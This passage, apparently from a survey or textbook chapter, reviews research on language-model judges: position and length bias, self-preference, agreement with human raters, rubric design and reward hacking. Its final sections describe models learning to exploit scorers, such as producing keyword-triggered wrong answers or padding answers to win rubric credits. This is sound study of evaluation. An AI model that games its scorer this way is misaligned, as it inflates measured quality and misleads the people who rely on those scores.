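Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which is better, so a judge that picks the answer in the same position both times must be wrong once. Zarei and colleagues used this fact to test judges without any human ratings. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared every pair of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs.

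The position that judges favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked whichever summary came first both times in 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

In one of the worst cases, reported by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) in *Who Judges Matters*, Google's Gemma 2 picked different winners in 79% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. A judge choosing at random would do so about half the time, so position must have affected Gemma 2's choices.

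In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from spring 2026, and measured how far the share of verdicts favouring the first answer was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. They switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, which may have affected the results.

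A judge can score low on this measure and still be very inconsistent, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In one of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 12.3%. Norman and colleagues' measure would put its bias at only 0.5 points, although swapping the summaries changed the winner in almost a quarter of pairs.

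The standard remedy is to run the judge on both orders and record a tie if the winners differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this along with asking for reasons before the verdict. Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and recording ties discards the pairs on which the judge was inconsistent. Zarei and colleagues tried letting the judge declare a tie. On its own, this made verdicts less consistent in six of eight cases, because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

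The tie option worked better when the judge also wrote an analysis first. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either. But judges then called 51% to 67% of comparisons a tie in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. When they simply had to choose the better summary, they named a consistent winner in 47% to 76% of pairs.

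### Longer answers

The same judges preferred the longer summary in 74% of the pairs they decided, and the winners were 13 to 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then made all summaries about a tenth as long as their articles. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back for revision until it was close enough to that length. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and winners were only about one word longer on average.

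Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on the verdicts of their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of general requests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011, compared with 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' first drafts. The two studies used different tasks, models and prompts, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their result to other prompts. A correlation so near zero is surprising, since fuller answers are often better.

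A preference for longer answers is not always a bias, because a longer summary may contain more of the important facts. Adding words that carry no information is a cleaner test of bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers in a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge (1.7 billion parameters) and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Usual remedies include telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length and cutting answers to the same length, though cutting can remove something useful.

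### A judge's own style

If a model ranks its own answers highly, they may simply be good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the measure is

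self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other models rank it fourth on average, the model has favoured its own answer by one place. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect slightly.

Awuni and colleagues show that a simpler measure can mislead. They compared four families of open models, with each judge assessing answers from other models in its family but never its own answers. The simpler measure compares a family's support for its own answers with its support for other families' answers, and it gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none. But Qwen's answers were popular with every judge, and Yi's were unpopular. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from Qwen's judges and 54.4% from the other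 families' judges, while Yi's received 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore had a bias of 7.6 points.

Judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because those answers are more predictable to them. Each judge gave the tokens in its own family's answers a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference removed 61% of the family effect in Awuni and colleagues' statistical model, though that does not prove that predictability causes the bias. A model may also apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. For example, a model that lists sources in its own medical advice may also give higher scores to answers that list them.

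Difficult questions can also make a judge falsely appear to favour its own answers, because a judge that can't solve a problem may prefer any plausible wrong answer, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similarly wrong one from an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

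A panel of judges from different companies can improve accuracy, but it helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one judge mostly share the same mistakes, with error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their mistakes were independent.

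### Agreement between judges and people

Yagubyan ran each of the 29 pairs 50 times per judge, with the answers in random order. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own most common verdict on that pair. If verdicts on a pair split 86 to 14, two runs agree only about three times in four. On about a third of the pairs, every verdict was the same, but on over a quarter, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the majority. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of pairs. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

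A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen3 8B had the strongest order bias of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges but was also among the most repeatable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two older judges score 300 answers three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 92% and 97% of answers, but their scores correlated only 0.34 and 0.28 with the average score from nine people. The people agreed almost perfectly with each other, so the low correlations came from the judges. The answers were written by GPT-2, a very weak model, so the result is a poor guide to how judges score good answers.

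In Raina and colleagues' legal study, the human ratings were less stable. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 cases about freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated its reasoning. All six could see the court's own reasoning, so the task was not entirely without a reference.

| Agreement on a 1-to-5 scale, corrected for chance | Law students | Judges |
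|---|---|---|
| How thorough the analysis is | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| How concise it is | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The judges agreed with each other on thoroughness more than the students did, but each judge's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a scoring pattern that differs from the students' and can't replace human raters.

The students' scores may be too noisy to support that conclusion. Nearly all of them were 4 or 5, so there was little variation to predict. Single-rater agreement was 0.09, which by a standard formula gives a three-person average a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then be expected to reach a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48. The estimate is rough because the coefficients are of different kinds, but it makes GPT-5.5's 0.33 look much better. The judges and the students also ranked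 the three prompts in the same order.

The results of Narayanan's study are harder to explain by noise. It uses 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B rate the same summaries and compared its scores with the average scores from each group.

| Correlation across the four qualities | With experts | With crowdworkers |
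|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Average of the three experts | – | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker, against the other four | – | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so their ratings were not random. But the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

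The experts and crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1%, the level expected by chance, in the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article, which all 16 summaries shared. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the experts also rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores in the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone.

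### One quality or several

These results allow two readings. In the first, every answer has one true quality, and each judge measures it with some noise and bias. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, turn this idea into a formula. In simplified form, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A are

a × q + b + c + noise

Here q is how strongly the whole panel favours A, a is how closely this judge follows the panel, b is the judge's general leaning towards A, and c is the effect of conditions such as the order of the answers. Fitting the formula to many verdicts shows which of them to distrust, without human ratings. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human vote 34% of the time overall, and about 20% of the time in the half of cases that the method rated safest.

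Under the second reading, there may be no single q to measure, because groups of people want different things. In many of the remaining 20% of disagreements, the voter might then have had different tastes from the panel. Norman and colleagues' results fit this idea. Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 with the labels in JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but only 0.49 with human preferences in MT-Bench. Ties in the human votes may account for part of that difference.

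Bradley–Terry scores cannot distinguish readers who consistently disagree with each other from readers who each vary in their choices. Suppose 60 readers out of 100 always prefer a short summary and 40 always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting score gap is log(60/40), or 0.41, in favour of the short one. A hundred identical readers who each choose the short one six times in ten would produce the same gap, and collecting more votes would make the estimate more precise without separating the two cases. In both cases, the reward model ranks the short summary first for everyone, which in the first case is the wrong choice for the same 40 people every time.

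Both readings are partly right. A judge that reverses its verdict when two summaries swap places is making an error by anyone's standard, and using a better judge or testing both orders can reduce such errors. But neither fix would make one score match both of Narayanan's groups. Developers who score summaries therefore need to state whose opinion the score estimates, and they need ratings that record each rater's group. Such data are rare. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan checked, only the one used in the study had separate groups rating the same individual answers in enough detail to reveal the disagreement.

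## Breaking quality into separate criteria: rubrics

A single score for a piece of advice combines several judgements, such as whether the advice is true, complete and short enough. A rubric separates these into a list of weighted criteria for one question, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met.

Each verdict is then a fixed-label classification with two labels, like "spam" and "not spam". The model can still write any string, but with three criteria the judge can return only eight sets of verdicts. People can check the judge by answering the same yes-or-no questions themselves. The hard part is now deciding which questions to ask and how much each one should count.

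### The weighted score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers both good and bad features. Criteria for things an answer should do have positive weights, and criteria for faults have negative ones:

score = [ Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g) ] ÷ Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the positive criteria, Σ₋ over the negative ones, and the sum in the denominator over all of them. An answer earns points by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones, and the score is between 0 and 1.

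The table applies an invented rubric to the two answers about ice.

| Criterion | Weight | Points for Answer A | Points for Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says ice is less dense than liquid water | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Is one sentence | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contains a false statement | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The rubric ranks the answers correctly, which none of the word-overlap measures did. But this depends on the judge treating "weighs less per unit volume" as equivalent to "less dense". A judge that looked for the exact words would give Answer A only 0.5. The judge still has to match meanings, but it checks for one claim at a time instead of comparing whole answers.

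The scale can mislead someone who reads 0.5 as "half right". "Penguins can swim" scores 0.5, well above Answer B, because it is one sentence and contains nothing false. This is harmless in GRPO, which compares only answers to the same question.

### Criteria written by experts

The best-known set of expert rubrics is HealthBench (2025), a test of medical advice. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for them, about ten per conversation. HealthBench also applies 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour, such as telling someone to seek emergency care, across 3,671 of the conversations.

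Few developers can hire 262 physicians, and training needs many more questions than a test does. Language models therefore write most rubrics for training.

### Checklists written from the request

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn 130,000 user requests into checklists. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one item was "Is the generated text in Spanish?" To find useful items, they collected answers to each request from four small models, then had Qwen2.5-72B list the ways an answer could fail and weight each item from 0 to 100. Training with checklists written from the request alone gave smaller gains.

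The 72-billion-parameter model then scored each answer from Qwen2.5-7B from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and a program averaged the scores. If code could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the code's result made up half of the item's score. The team kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the smaller model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average.

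The table compares this with training on the same kind of pairs, but chosen by other scorers. The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure its win rate against GPT-4.

| Scorer that chose the better answer | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
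| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8 billion parameters | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists caused no loss on any test. They gained almost nothing on the strict version of IFEval shown here, but gained 2.3 points on a looser version that ignores small formatting differences. Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval.

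The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same judge. Without a checklist, the judge made the model worse on all five tests. In one example, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages, but with the checklist it gave them 95 and 0. The checking code explains only part of the difference, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without the code.

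On a set of difficult chat comparisons, checklist scores picked the answer people preferred 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork's scores. Agreement with people is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a scorer will work as a reward.

### Rubrics written from reference answers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, with a reference answer for each question as a guide. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

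These rubrics can cover more than the reference answer does. One question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer is only that it dissolves better in ethanol, but most of the rubric's seven criteria are about the missing explanation. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign to the four labels, the reference answer would score about 0.36 on its own rubric.

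For a direct comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria. The table shows the test scores in percent.

| What the judge did in training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rated it from 1 to 10 after reading a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

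In the top row, the judge saw the reference while grading, whereas in the bottom row only the model that wrote the rubric saw it. Adding a reference to plain ratings raised the score by 7.8 points, adding a rubric raised it by 8.1, and adding both raised it by 12.0. A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and each still helped when the other was present. Physician-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, no better than model-written ones. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers reached only 20.4%.

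HealthBench favours rubrics because it scores answers against criteria itself. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the main tests, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit that judge. On a multiple-choice science test, where neither problem arises, rubrics had a smaller advantage over plain ratings, of up to 7% in relative terms. The benefit also varied with the judge. In another experiment with four judges, rubrics raised the final score by 4.7 points with the smallest judge but by only 0.1 points with one twice its size.

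### Separate verdicts or one overall rating

The rubric scores in that table are single ratings that the judge gave after reading all the criteria, not totals from the weighted formula. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up separate verdicts on each criterion with fixed weights, but this did less well overall, and they describe such sums as brittle.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy institute RAND, reports a similar result for grading. The study compared five ways for a model to score open-ended answers, using five models and four sets of expert-graded answers, and measured the average gap between the model's score and the experts'. Grading with a single rubric reduced this gap the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the task into separate criteria and having software rewrite the grading prompt both consistently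 did worse than simpler methods. Working through a list of items sometimes helped when the model was small or the list was very long. In several cases, the single rubric was at least as accurate as human graders without expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

So a judge seems to benefit from reading the criteria, but not necessarily from ruling on them one at a time. One possible reason is that a judge giving an overall rating can mark down a poor answer that narrowly meets every criterion, which adding up separate verdicts can't do. But separate verdicts show where an answer lost points, so people can find and correct a particular mistake.

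### Whether concrete criteria explain high agreement

In some tests, judges and people agree on nearly all of these separate verdicts. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, on 842 professional tasks. Two experts edited the criteria, splitting compound ones and adding explicit conditions for passing and failing. On 941 decisions from 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.5, the judge, agreed with a human checker about 96% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 64%, because most verdicts were passes. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either did with the human.

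An obvious explanation, supported by some evidence, is that concrete questions have clear answers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) found that judges agreed with people 78% to 84% of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on answers about culture. On task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics for the same answers, it was 58% and 66% as high.

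But the criteria can't be the whole explanation, because a different judge graded the same criteria differently. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 regraded the 50 *SkillForgeBench* tasks, the average share of criteria met by one agent, working without written guidance, fell from 78.4% under GPT-5.5 to 67.9%. The two judges must therefore have disagreed on at least 10.5% of the criteria in an average task, about three times the rate at which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human across all settings. All-or-nothing scoring magnified such differences. With guidance, the same agent met every completion criterion on 52% of tasks when GPT-5.5 graded them, but on 30% when Sonnet did. The three agents that both judges graded kept the same ranking.

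Human experts can also disagree about yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met one of the 34 standard criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The criterion being judged explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and a model based on the criterion's wording and the answer's length explained only about 1%. Missing context or unclear phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

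This is not a strong test of concrete wording, because most of the 34 criteria required an evaluation and few concerned a plain fact. A criterion such as "gives the dose in milligrams" might have produced much less disagreement. The *SkillForgeBench* judge could also inspect files and a record of the agent's actions, whereas a physician has to decide whether advice was suitable for a patient described in a few lines.

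*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested the effect of clearer wording. Five judges scored summaries, medical answers and chat replies, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the criteria on which the five disagreed most. On the summaries, chance-corrected agreement among the judges rose by 0.07 from 0.58, but their scores came no closer to the experts' ratings. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which criteria were rewritten. On the other two datasets, the rewriting made no clear difference to the judges' agreement with each other or with human ratings.

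Judges can also disagree with people more often in one direction than the other. In the study by Goel and colleagues, judges agreed with people on 89% to 98% of the criteria that people marked as not met, but on only 22% to 49% of those that people marked as met. If the people were right, J was at most 0.47, so even the best judge cut the score difference between meeting and missing a criterion by more than half.

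### Criteria with several parts

A medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues requires the answer to "correctly identify and apply the formula" for a dose. An answer that states the formula and then makes an arithmetic mistake meets half of this criterion, but the judge can only mark it as met or unmet.

Judges often accept a criterion that an answer doesn't fully meet. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 verdicts in which the judge used for training accepted a criterion and three stronger judges all rejected it. In 36% of them, the answer had satisfied only part of a compound criterion. In another 35%, the judge had credited something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29% it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for a weak judge and a strong one, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

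Splitting a compound criterion makes each part easier to judge but changes what earns points. Suppose a criterion worth 4 points asks for the right dose at the right time. If it is split into two criteria worth 2 points each, an answer with the right dose at the wrong time gets half credit, even though it might be useless or dangerous. Under the original criterion, that answer gets no credit, but only if the judge notices the wrong time.

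### Where the weights come from

The weights in the ice rubric are invented, and small changes to them can reverse a ranking. Compare these two answers:

- "Ice is less dense than liquid water. That is why it floats."
- "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water, which is densest at 10 °C."

The two-sentence answer loses 2 points for its length and scores 0.8. The answer with the wrong temperature loses 3 points and scores 0.7. If length were worth 3 points and accuracy 2, the scores would swap, and training would favour the false answer. Few people would choose those weights for this question, but a rubric with ten criteria involves many such trade-offs, and nobody is likely to check them all.

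There is little evidence that carefully chosen weights help. Gunjal and colleagues' trained model scored 37.2% when the rubrics included importance labels and 38.8% when they didn't. Keeping only the Essential criteria gave 34.9%. These differences may be partly noise, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in another of their experiments. The results still suggest that having enough criteria matters more than grading their importance.

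Some faults should not be offset by strengths elsewhere. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to write small web applications. An application with invalid code scores 0, and one that fails to run scores 0.1. The rubric applies only to working applications, which score more than 0.2 and up to 1, with deductions for each unmet requirement. An attractive design therefore can't make up for a program that doesn't start. A similar rule for the ice question could cap the score of any answer that contains a false statement, regardless of the answer's length.

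### What a rubric leaves out

Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. For the ice question, one criterion covers the main point, but no list could cover every possible false statement. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from model-written rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench were somewhat better, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%.

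In the ice rubric, the criterion "contains a false statement" is meant to cover every error. To apply it, the judge has to find and check every claim without a reference, so the judgement is as open as before even though there are only two possible labels. A narrower criterion, such as "says ice is more dense than water", is easy to apply but doesn't catch the wrong temperature. These gaps matter most in training, where a model can learn to add whatever the rubric lists while other qualities get worse.

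A defender of rubrics can reply that an overall score involves the same choices but hides them. A judge that gives an answer 7 out of 10 has also weighed accuracy against length, but nobody can see how much weight each received. Viswanathan and colleagues make this point about judges without a checklist, which must determine what to consider. A reward model learns its trade-offs from thousands of votes by people who may have disagreed about them. With a rubric, a physician can at least object that a missing warning should lower the score more than a long paragraph does, and someone can change the weights.

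The reply is sound about weights, but less so about omissions. A judge with no list can still mark down a fault that nobody foresaw, whereas a weighted sum leaves out anything that no criterion mentions. Viswanathan and colleagues ran into this when their models began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer. They added a small overall judgement to every checklist, in the form of a maximum-weight item on whether the response directly addressed the request, without unnecessary material and in a suitable tone.

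## Training a model to raise the score

The overviews that Viswanathan and colleagues' models learned to write are an example of reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without improving, or while reducing, the quality that reward is meant to measure. A scorer accurate enough to compare two finished models can still lead to reward hacking when a developer trains a model on its scores.

### Why training finds a scorer's mistakes

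People usually test a scorer by counting its mistakes on a fixed set of answers, but training samples millions of new answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong training pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the scorer's training data, and that superficial features can decide the scores of such answers. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

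Training can greatly increase a small scoring error. Suppose a model gets a hard question right once in 1,000 tries, and once in 100 tries it gives a kind of wrong answer that the scorer always accepts. Before training, the measured accuracy would be 1.1% instead of 0.1%, only one percentage point too high. By the formula given earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, about 22,000 if β is 0.1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. After this, 9% of the answers are right and 90.5% are wrong but accepted, so the measured accuracy is almost 100%.

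On an easier question that the model gets right half the time, the same mistake would account for only 2% of the answers at the optimum. The harm depends on how common the wrongly accepted answers are compared with the right ones.

### Overoptimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect systematically. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

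The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which a program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

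The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question, and falls to 0.8 when d is 4. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

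Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with high proxy scores partly picks lucky ones. The expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, at a rate of

variance of gold ÷ (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. The gains are smaller than they look, but they never turn into losses. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or something other than noise affected the result.

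Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality as judged by GPT-4.

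### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of scorer error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as its format. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it can't learn to exploit random errors.

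Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, as derived earlier, so they mainly slow learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, reducing J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

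J does not explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed its progress. Qwen models may also be unusually tolerant of bad rewards. In another experiment in the survey, completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama models gained little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them.

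Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and deliberately added mistakes to the checker. In one run, the checker also accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the perfect checker. With a different word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

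The two results differ because the models learned the style of answer that went with each word. One word led to answers with made-up results, while the other could be added to correct working. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect scorer would give to answers containing a feature such as one of these words. When a feature was common at first and its conditional advantage was negative, accuracy collapsed. When it was common and the advantage was positive, accuracy usually plateaued. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because they did not come with correct answers.

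A scorer's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another run, the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every answer, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving. The team then halved the accepted range to cover only numbers on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

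Wrongly rejecting correct answers was much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. These experiments used one simple task and artificial errors, but models can also find weaknesses in real scorers. For example, some language models used as judges accept replies with almost no content.

### What happened when models trained on rubrics

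Mahmoud and colleagues studied reward hacking with rubrics, where the score depends on a judge's verdicts as well as on the choice of criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training scorer and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided a reference but was not used in training.

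Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. It made 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The three figures add up to 100%, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts, not the false positive and false negative rates that the formula for J needs. If the panel had marked 30% of the criteria as met, for example, GPT-4o-mini would have accepted 14.7% of the unmet criteria and rejected 22.7% of the met ones. J would then be 0.63, whereas using the shares directly would give 0.83. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects.

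Every 25 steps, the team looked for new credits, which are criteria that the training scorer marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

For example, if an answer gains credits worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects only the 5-point credit, the rate is 50%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

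| Questions | Wrong new credits with GPT-4o-mini | Wrong new credits with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak medical scorer, the model did improve at first. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36. The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, not a count of mistakes, so part of its rise may reflect a shortage of real improvements late in training. The rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

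Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak scorer rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong scorer reached 0.316.

A better scorer did not solve the second problem, the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model from the strong medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. Three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%.

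| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

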